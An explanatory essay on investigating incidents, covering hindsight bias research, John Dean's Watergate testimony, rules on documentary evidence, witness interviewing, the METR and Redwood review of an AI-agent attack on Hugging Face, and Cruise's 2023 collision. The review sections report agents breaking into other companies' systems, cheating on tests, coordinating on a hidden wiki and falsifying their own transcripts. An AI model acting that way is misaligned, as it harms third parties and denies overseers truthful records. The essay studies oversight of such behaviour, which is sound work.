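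Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It doesn't normally protect an existing document just because the client has given the lawyer a copy, and Molo made roughly this objection. Later that day, Agnolucci also argued that Musk's side had known about the memo and never asked for it. Molo disagreed and said he would take the matter to the court. Whoever was right, court-ordered production depends on what the lawyers request, so the documents from a lawsuit are not a complete archive. Privilege may also keep private what Sutskever told WilmerHale, the law firm that interviewed him for the new board's review of the dismissal.

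When a party withholds documents as privileged, it usually has to list them in enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim of privilege. Even if the documents stay secret, the list may show, for example, that a company's lawyers exchanged messages about a safety review on a particular day, which can contradict a claim that nobody had raised the subject.

Only part of Sutskever's deposition, which his lawyers had designated highly confidential, is public. The excerpts jump from page 169 to page 300, so he may have qualified an answer in the missing pages. In the plain-text copy that circulates online, some questions and answers about the Brockman memo seem to be out of order, and one answer that sounds like Sutskever's appears under his lawyer's name. Quotations from that exchange should follow the court's copy.

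## Weighing what people remember afterwards

If nobody wrote down what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, investigators can only ask the two men what they remember. Most investigations face this problem because people settle so much in conversation. Even honest witnesses can misremember what somebody said. Once they know how things turned out, they can also misremember how likely that outcome seemed beforehand, which is harder to catch because few people write down what they expect to happen.

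### Experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, though for most of them it was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, judging by the description.

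One group of students who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the students who had read of an outcome thought it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading of an outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' slowness in learning caution at 5.78, compared with 4.28 among students who had read of no outcome.

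A higher estimate isn't always a mistake, since an outcome can teach people something about the situation that led to it. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator makes much the same kind of guess when deciding whether an engineer should have seen a problem coming.

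People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, before the trip took place. Later they asked the students, without warning, to recall or reconstruct those estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly gave higher figures than their original ones. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. This increase is less reliable than it looks, because the 84% counts some students twice and because the bias was weaker after the longer gap for events that students believed had not happened.

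If the staff who responded to OpenAI's alert of 27 June were asked in September how worried they had been, some might sincerely remember more worry than they had felt. An employee who says "I knew this would happen" may be reporting their memory honestly, but a message from June would be much better evidence of what they expected then.

Hindsight bias appears in most studies, but the effect is moderate in size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. This is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of the people who don't.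 Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) called the effect small in *The hindsight bias*, an earlier analysis of 122 studies, but the correlation of 0.17 they reported converts to about 0.35 on the same scale, which is close to the 2004 figure.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60, and failures in 2024 and 2025. A study needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39, so a failed replication smaller than that is weak evidence. The failures justify some caution about Fischhoff's original numbers, but hardly justify dismissing the larger body of research.

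### When professionals judge other professionals

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if nobody could have known that it would. Hindsight bias, by contrast, concerns how likely the outcome seemed. A reviewer could accept that an accident was unlikely and still blame the person who took the risk more harshly because it happened.

In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other, and each reviewer saw only one version. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points, and it rose by 28 when they made the opposite change. The reviewers'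 expertise did not stop the severity of the injury from affecting how they judged the care. A 2019 paper by Edward Banham-Hall and Sian Stevens, cited in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*, reports that hindsight also distorts clinicians' reviews of old case notes.

An AI laboratory could use this design by mixing the alert of 27 June with other alerts from that month and asking security engineers who did not know the outcome which alerts justified stopping a run. It would now be hard to find security engineers who haven't heard of the Hugging Face attack, but the method would work for less famous incidents.

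### John Dean and the White House tapes

Investigators can seldom check testimony about an old conversation against a recording. The Watergate scandal was an exception. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings at which White House officials had discussed covering up their links to a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. He had prepared a 245-page statement without notes or a diary, using newspaper cuttings to work out what he had been doing on each date. His memory seemed so good that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Nixon turned out to have secretly taped the conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the tapes.

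Dean remembered the meeting of 15 September 1972 poorly. He testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, praising his work and saying he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men indicted that day. According to the transcript, Nixon opened with none of these remarks. He did praise Dean later in the meeting, in a striking phrase that Dean didn't mention to the senators. Dean also claimed to have warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel, but he had actually assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Yet Dean was right that Nixon knew of the cover-up and approved of it, which was what the committee most needed to know.

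Dean's account of 21 March 1973 was much better for the first hour, when he had delivered a report prepared in advance, including a line about a cancer close to the presidency. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Nixon's chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had joined them. Nixon said several times that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered the offer but placed it at a meeting eight days earlier, where the transcript shows no such offer. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning towards Haldeman as he made it.

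Neisser thought that what feels like a memory of one event often stands for a series of similar ones, and he called such memories "repisodic". Dean had repeatedly heard Nixon talk about the money, so he remembered the gist but attached it to the wrong occasion. On this view, a witness who is reliable about how people generally behaved can still be unreliable about any particular occasion.

One case can show that this combination is possible, but not how common it is. Neisser guessed that Dean had reconstructed more than most people would, because he was ambitious and the stakes were so high. Neisser could check only two of the meetings against apparently unedited transcripts. Dean's account of the more recent meeting was better, so the shorter delay may have helped as well as his preparation. Neisser also knew from the start that the Watergate trials had vindicated Dean. A witness with a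 false general impression could misremember conversations in the same way and be wrong about the larger facts too.

The accusations against Altman include both kinds of claim. Several former colleagues have described a habit of telling different people different things, and they may remember that fairly well. But whether Altman misled the directors about the DSB in winter 2022 depends on the words he used at one meeting, the kind of detail on which Dean's testimony was weakest. Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode can be checked against a 2023 version in Sutskever's memo. Her later testimony agrees with that version, so her account has not changed much since then, although the first version could still have been mistaken.

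### Should documents always win?

The best-known legal argument for trusting documents over memory comes from *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, an English commercial case about events spanning several years. *Evidence based on recollection*, the relevant section of the judgment (Leggatt, 2013), argues that the courts had not properly absorbed a century of research on memory. People wrongly assume that a vivid memory is likely to be accurate and that a confident witness is likely to be right. The judge wrote that people revise their memories when they recall them, and may absorb other people's information as their own.

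Leggatt thought litigation made this worse. Witnesses often have a stake in the result or feel loyal to the side that called them. In a passage of *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* that Baker (2021) discusses, Leggatt described how a witness gives a statement long after the events, often through several drafts, then rereads it with the documents months later before going into court. By then, he argued, the witness may be remembering the paperwork more than the events.

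Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial trial should place "little, if any, reliance" on recollections of meetings and conversations, in a passage that the law firm Reed Smith quotes. The judge should rely instead on documents and on known or probable facts. He still considered testimony useful, mainly because cross-examination lets a court test the documents and learn about a witness's motives and working habits.

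Other judges then had to decide how far Leggatt's remarks applied. *Kogan v Martin* (2019) was a dispute between two former partners, Julia Kogan and Nicholas Martin, over who had written the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge dismissed much of Kogan's evidence as "vague and rambling", according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Witness statements and the fallibility of memory*. Lane, a barrister who reviewed the appeal, reports that the judge had read Leggatt's remarks as an "admonition" against relying on recollection at all.

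The Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) explains that, according to the court, *Gestmin* laid down no general principle for assessing evidence and was one of several judicial reminders that memory is fallible. A judge still has to weigh testimony alongside the documents. This matters most when people had no reason to write things down, as when a couple discuss scenes for a script at home. The court ordered a new trial, at which a different judge found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share.

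Documents can also be wrong without anyone having lied. *Memory and the documentary record in cases involving disputes of fact* (Beeton, 2019) describes a judge's doubts about the *Gestmin* approach in a medical negligence claim where the written record was itself in dispute. In a later commercial case, *Jaffe v Greybull*, two witnesses whom the judge considered honest disagreed about what one of them had said at a meeting some eight years earlier. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* reports that one of the witnesses had written a note within a day. Such a note protects against eight years of forgetting, but if the writer misunderstood the conversation, the note preserves the misunderstanding. Wikborg Rein, another law firm, concludes from the case that a party can challenge a contemporaneous document without accusing its author of dishonesty.

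Leggatt's advice is sound for exact words and dates when a decent record exists, but it is less useful for learning the reasons behind a decision. A ticket might record that the responders advised against stopping a run, but not which explanations they had considered or whether anyone had disagreed aloud. Only the people involved can supply that, so an investigator who ignored them would not learn why the decision was made.

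### Do the findings apply to AI laboratories?

None of these experiments tested staff at AI laboratories, so applying them there takes judgement. Those staff probably do show hindsight bias, though. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, reports that it has been found in many countries, among young and old people, and in settings as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought its main causes might be cognitive rather than motivational. If so, even engineers with nothing to hide would show it.

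The size of the effect varies with the circumstances, so it would be wrong to subtract 10.8 points from an engineer's remembered level of concern and treat the result as what the engineer really thought. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task changed the effect. Fischhoff's students, who were judging a war in Nepal, also had no reputation at stake, whereas people who worked on a failed test have jobs and possibly lawsuits to think about.

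### Interviewing witnesses

An interviewer should let witnesses tell the story in their own words before showing them any documents. Leggatt explains the danger of doing otherwise in his account of trial preparation, and experiments support him. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed students slides of a car at a road sign, then asked a question that mentioned either the right sign or a wrong one. Later, 75% of the students asked about the right sign picked the correct slide, against 41% of those asked about the wrong one. A reference to "the warning of 27 June" could similarly distort the memory of a witness who had never thought of the alert as a warning.

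The free account may leave out a lot, because people forget a great deal. In *Jaffe*, the witnesses accepted that their "unrefreshed" memories were unreliable or non-existent. The interviewer should therefore keep the first account, show the documents afterwards and record what the witness adds or changes. It also helps to ask what the witness has already read. After the Hugging Face incident, anyone at OpenAI could read several published timelines, and a witness who had studied them might repeat their contents as memories. Published histories can also contain hindsight bias. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have documented it in Wikipedia articles.

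It is better to ask witnesses what options seemed open at the time, and what they expected from each, than to ask them to forget how things ended and say what they thought. Fischhoff's students couldn't forget the outcome in this way, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, are more hopeful and write that strategies for reducing the bias have worked in various areas. After asking about options, the interviewer can ask questions whose answers a record might confirm, such as what the witness did next and whom they told. Someone who remembers being alarmed but went straight back to routine work may have been less alarmed than they now believe.

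For every important statement, the interviewer should ask how the witness knows it. Sutskever appreciated the difference between firsthand and secondhand knowledge only after the event. People can also misremember who said what in a conversation they attended. Dean told the senators that Nixon had cited the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover on the bugging of an earlier campaign. The bugging did come up, but it was Dean who mentioned Hoover.

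Witnesses should give their accounts separately, preferably before they have discussed the incident with each other. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues (2003) showed pairs of people different films of the same event and let some of the pairs talk about it. 71% of those who talked later reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen. Laboratory staff will usually have discussed an incident in meetings and on Slack within hours, so an interviewer can seldom reach them first. The interviewer can still ask each witness whom they have talked to, which helps in judging how much weight their agreement deserves.

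An interviewer who writes down "I do not recall" as "no" records a denial the witness never made. Pressing the witness to remember can be just as harmful. When Senator Howard Baker asked Dean whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean replied, "I can't recall it." Baker kept asking for Nixon's words, and after several more questions Dean said Nixon had told him he appreciated how difficult the job had been. Dean agreed that this was close to the exact language, but the transcript of the opening conversation contains nothing like it. Neisser thought the hard questioning might even have made Dean more believable.

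## Judging an investigation that depends on the company's permission

Outsiders can seldom interview a laboratory's staff or read its logs, so they usually rely on reviewers the company has let in. People may then call the result an independent investigation, whatever the terms were. To judge one, a reader should ask who chose the questions, the dates and the records, who paid, and who could remove material from the report. The reader should also ask whom the reviewers interviewed, how much of the evidence they published, and whether they were free to contradict the company.

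OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work on the Hugging Face incident, so most of these questions have public answers.

### The scope OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July METR published a post on how outsiders should investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. The next day it agreed to much narrower terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR wanted, and Wijk and colleagues describe the access it received.

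| What METR proposed | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
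| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over three visits |

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. It was fair, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But it also shifted some attention from OpenAI's models to a test that other people wrote.

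The agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. For example, the alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators' remit did not include judging how OpenAI's staff had handled it.

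OpenAI set those dates as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model had gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support the end date. Stopping there is reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it leaves out the following days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

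The lack of access to the main model seriously limited the investigation. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a model can be run again. With access, the investigators could have put the unreleased model in a similar situation without a message board and counted how often it attacked anyone. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This precaution is understandable, since the model had just broken into another company, but it left the investigators with only the records of what the model had already done.

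METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. This seems to matter less as a gift than as a source of OpenAI's control over the investigation. OpenAI's filters against hacking content hindered the work until OpenAI let the investigators use Sol without them. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI also gave them a tenfold increase in the limit on how fast they could process text. A less willing company could have greatly slowed the work without formally refusing anything.

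Even so, six days was too short. The investigators ran twelve searches for different behaviours across all the transcripts, but they didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including one for agents evading automated security checks.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left one extract out because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

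The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, they could have used this statement to warn readers. Other reviewers could usefully include a similar statement, though it covers only information important to the conclusions. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI trained the unreleased model learns only that OpenAI removed some of that information to protect its intellectual property.

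OpenAI also commented on four drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They had begun the first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to them the morning after they left.

METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admit in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but say they stand by their substantive claims.

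This is unusually candid, though readers still can't tell which sentences were affected. The pressure was towards milder wording, so any bias probably made the report too mild. The unflattering findings are therefore unlikely to be exaggerated, and the praise in the same report, such as the remark that OpenAI was "very forthcoming", deserves slightly less trust.

The investigators could still disagree with OpenAI's account, as they did about the agents' motive. They also disclosed how much was missing from the transcripts OpenAI first selected.

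But they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was out of scope. Their work therefore shouldn't be read as an endorsement of the report, even though OpenAI drew on their findings.

### The critics' case

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports several objections to these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

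The comparison is fair about the time and, if anything, understates the amount of reading. It is less accurate about the wreckage. OpenAI erased some early messages when it replaced its Artifactory server, but it says it has locked the main model away rather than deleted it. An investigator with legal powers might still be able to demand access.

David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI. He told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that it wants to stay on good terms with the company. His concern doesn't depend on anyone at METR acting in bad faith. OpenAI and three other companies supplied internal models and confidential information for METR's May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. A company that felt badly treated could decline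 to take part next time. Krueger wanted "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they needed.

Politicians focused on the investigation's scope. US Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned" about how limited it was. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had allowed data from only one week. The formal period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the one-week figure is right in practice.

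An episode that became public in early September shows why the scope mattered. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and said it was similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed.

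METR's question about a broader pattern could have brought out evidence like the wiki. The investigators had even come across a hint of such a pattern. They mention in a footnote that several researchers told them the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. With a wider brief, the investigators could have asked for a list of the places where this had happened.

The critics therefore have good reason to object to what the investigation left out. The report doesn't mention other incidents, but that isn't evidence that there were none. The objections are a much weaker reason to doubt what the investigators found within their scope, especially where a finding embarrassed OpenAI.

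### What the return visits changed

Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and they call the exercise an "excellent precedent". Their best evidence is what they learned about why the agents attacked and how they had organised themselves. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its own side, but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning and most of their messages to one another. Without access to these, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of both.

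The investigators' first visit was supposed to be the only one, but it would not have been enough. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, but they did not get the full copy of the message board until late on the last day, 31 July. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

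Two days later they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records, but said they were willing to proceed with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the full set would take substantially more time to assemble, and invited them back to clarify how it had put the existing records together.

On the second visit, 5 and 6 August, they decoded files from the message board and started tracing messages to the agents that had written them. They could now describe the main kinds of message, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They also learned from the tracing how incomplete their transcripts were, and said so in their next draft. OpenAI checked the result and invited them back to examine a fuller set.

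They learned only on the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. With the fuller set, they could also work out which agents had read which messages, and from that how the large joint projects had developed. All the graphs in the published report use this set.

This history gives reasons both to trust and to doubt an investigation that depends on the company's permission. OpenAI gave the investigators data that made the incident look worse, though it did not have to. But under the terms it first offered, the report would have missed the falsified entries and had no sound basis for saying how many agents joined the attack.

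The right to publish gaps in the records may have given the investigators some leverage, because a company has a reason to supply missing records if the alternative is a public statement that most of them are missing. OpenAI may instead have wanted a better report, and its motive is hard to establish from the sequence of drafts. Either way, a reviewer who cannot compel a company to hand over records should at least insist on the right to say which ones it withheld.

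If reviewers always accept whatever terms they are offered, companies have little reason to offer better ones. But if METR had refused OpenAI's terms, the public would probably know much less about the attack, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI would have made a better offer.

### A review that left no written report

The review of Altman's dismissal had fewer public safeguards. The directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 agreed to leave only if there was an investigation. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale. Altman had a say in who supervised the inquiry into his own conduct. During the negotiations, he sent Microsoft's chief executive a proposed list of directors that included Taylor and Summers, and suggested that "bret handles the investigation".

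In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay and published a summary of about 800 words. According to the summary, the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. People involved in the review later told reporters that OpenAI had released no report because nobody had written one. The lawyers had briefed Summers and Taylor orally.

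Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the interviewers cared only about the events around the dismissal, not about Altman's honesty over a longer period. Others hesitated to share their concerns because they doubted the lawyers would protect their anonymity.

Some of the lawyers defended the review as an "independent, careful, comprehensive review that followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor also called it thorough and independent, and said the oral briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Companies sometimes avoid written findings to limit their legal liability, so the lack of a written report doesn't show that the lawyers did poor work.

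Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the review was sound. Taylor's public statement that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal rests on this review. A reader can't find out how the lawyers assessed Sutskever's memo and Murati's account, or whether they examined the DSB's records. Accounts also differ on who heard the findings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie.

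Other companies have published more. Uber released a thirteen-page summary of an outside firm's recommendations in 2017, and the robotaxi company Cruise published its lawyers' full report on a 2023 crash. METR and Redwood also worked under restrictive terms, but readers can see those terms and dispute the reasoning.

### Investigators who don't need permission

Transport accident investigations are an example of a review in which the company does not control access. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence or testify. It decides for itself which questions to pursue and which dates matter.

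The NTSB still depends on companies for expertise. It invites manufacturers and operators to join an investigation as "parties" because their engineers understand the equipment best. Parties help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but they don't write the analysis. They also agree not to release information about the investigation without the NTSB's approval.

In 2018 the NTSB was investigating a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, involving a Tesla on Autopilot. After Tesla published its own statements about the cause, the NTSB removed the company as a party to the investigation, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The investigation continued, and the NTSB kept its power to demand records. METR's investigation would probably have ended if METR had fallen out with OpenAI in August.

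The NTSB normally opens a public docket for a major accident, with factual reports, interview records and technical data, so outsiders can check much of its reasoning. It withholds some material, including the audio from cockpit voice recorders, and can also protect trade secrets. But the law lets the NTSB disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to object. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself whether to disclose its reasoning extracts and training methods.

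American law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and witnesses to be frank. An AI company that publishes its own incident report has no such protection.

This approach has drawbacks. A major NTSB investigation often takes a year or more, whereas Wijk and colleagues published about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. AI models may change a good deal in a year, so the findings could be less useful by then. Besides legal powers, a public investigator would need staff who could analyse millions of machine actions and keep a dangerous model secure. Many people with those skills work for AI companies or depend on them for access.

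### Proposals, and what companies have adopted

METR proposed in July that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in detail. A narrow first investigation would establish the basic facts quickly, and a fuller one would take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that METR would also like investigators to be able to remove parts of a model's training data and see how its behaviour changes. This would help to identify causes, but it would require far more cooperation than OpenAI gave in August.

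Blumenthal wants to require independent audits through his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like the Hugging Face attack, and that lawmakers should expand them so the public learns about the next one. OpenAI said in September that it was writing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents.

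The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki. The Act also lets the Commission investigate by demanding documents, requesting access to a model and appointing independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are closer to the NTSB's than anything METR had, though it is less clear how far they apply to a research model that a company never put on the market.

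Since August, companies have mostly made voluntary commitments. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but the Associated Press described it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court.

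Embedded evaluators could fix one of the problems METR faced in July, because they would already be inside the company when an incident began. They might see the records before the company replaced a server or cut off access to a model, and could ask about earlier incidents without negotiating a new scope. But people who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to depend on its goodwill even more than visitors do. The contracts will therefore matter more than the pledges, particularly the terms on whether a company can remove an evaluator after a critical finding and who decides what the evaluator may publish.

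## Reconstructing who knew what, and when

A company may have thousands of employees, and something one of them saw at 4 a.m. may not have reached the person who briefed a regulator at 10. Headlines after an incident often obscure this by saying that the company knew. An investigator can work out who knew what, and when, with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each important date or time. Each cell records what the person knew by then and the source.

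The table should also show how far a warning got. If it existed only in data that nobody had opened, that points to poor monitoring. If an engineer saw it but nobody with authority heard about it, the company's reporting lines failed. If it reached a manager who could have acted on it, for example by stopping a test or correcting a statement, and the manager carried on, the investigator has to ask whether that was reasonable at the time.

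A message in which someone mentions a fact is good evidence that they knew it, while a meeting invitation shows only that they could have learned it there. Someone who says months later that they didn't know is relying on memory, and often has a reason to say so. The lack of a record showing that they knew doesn't prove they didn't, either. A message from the time in which they ask about the fact would be better evidence that they didn't know it.

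### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed that the taxi moved again after stopping.

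Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published their report in January. The report quotes staff messages with the times they were sent, so readers can build their own table and compare it with the lawyers' conclusions.

Evidence of the dragging existed almost immediately. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the taxi had stopped and photographed the trail. The photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but its records can't show who looked at the photographs. The full 45-second video from the car was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff did not get a link until 6:28 a.m. because the system alerted them only after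 it processed the rest of the car's data.

Matt Wood, an engineer and Cruise's director of systems integrity, is the first employee whose own messages show that he had worked out what happened. At 3:45 a.m. he posted his conclusion in the emergency Slack channel, and when a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the vehicle while it kept moving, he replied, "I believe so". The channel had 77 employees in it at the time, but the exchange shows only that Wood and the colleague knew. Two interviewees also remembered hearing about the dragging on the overnight video call, and one thought it was before 4 a.m., when his shift ended. They may have heard people discussing Wood's post, or somebody may have known earlier.

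More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:25 Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and five other senior leaders about it. The table below covers eight people up to 1 p.m. that day. By then, Cruise had briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the DMV.

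| Person | By 6:00 a.m. | By 10:30 a.m., when the NHTSA briefing began | By 1:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Wood, engineer | Knew (his Slack post) | Knew (same post) | Knew (same post) |
| Gil West, chief operating officer | Could have known (joined the emergency response) | Knew (his 6:25 message) | Knew (same message) |
| Kyle Vogt, chief executive | Could have known (joined the emergency response) | Almost certainly knew (West's message; interviews about a 6:45 leaders' meeting) | Knew (interviews about a 12:40 meeting) |
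| Alicia Fenrick, deputy general counsel | No evidence | Knew (notes of a preparatory meeting) | Knew (same notes) |
| Prashanthi Raman, government affairs | Could have known (joined the emergency response) | Could have known (listed at the 6:00 meeting), but denies it (interview) | Very probably knew (attended a presentation by engineers) |
| David Estrada, head of government affairs | Could have known (member of the Slack channel) | Could have known (same channel) | Could have known (also attended the DMV briefing) |
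| Jeff Bleich, chief legal officer | Could have known (joined the emergency response) | Says he did not know (interview) | Says he learned around noon (interview) |
| Paralegal who wrote the first NHTSA report | No evidence | Says he did not know (interview) | Says he did not know (interview) |

The lawyers found that more than 100 employees "were informed" of the dragging before the briefings. The figure is probably about right, but it rests largely on meeting attendance. One engineer messaged Wood at 6:17 to say he had joined the crisis meeting late and ask whether anyone had mentioned the car's movement. Wood answered, "Not yet. I will raise." Anyone who left the call before Wood raised it would be on the attendance list without having heard about the dragging.

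The lawyers also concluded that Raman and Bleich went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. The published evidence for this is mainly their own interviews, and Raman was on the list for the 6:00 meeting. A safer conclusion would have been that Raman says she did not know. Some people could plausibly have missed the news, though. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some of the staff briefing officials learned of the dragging "on the fly", while watching the video with them.

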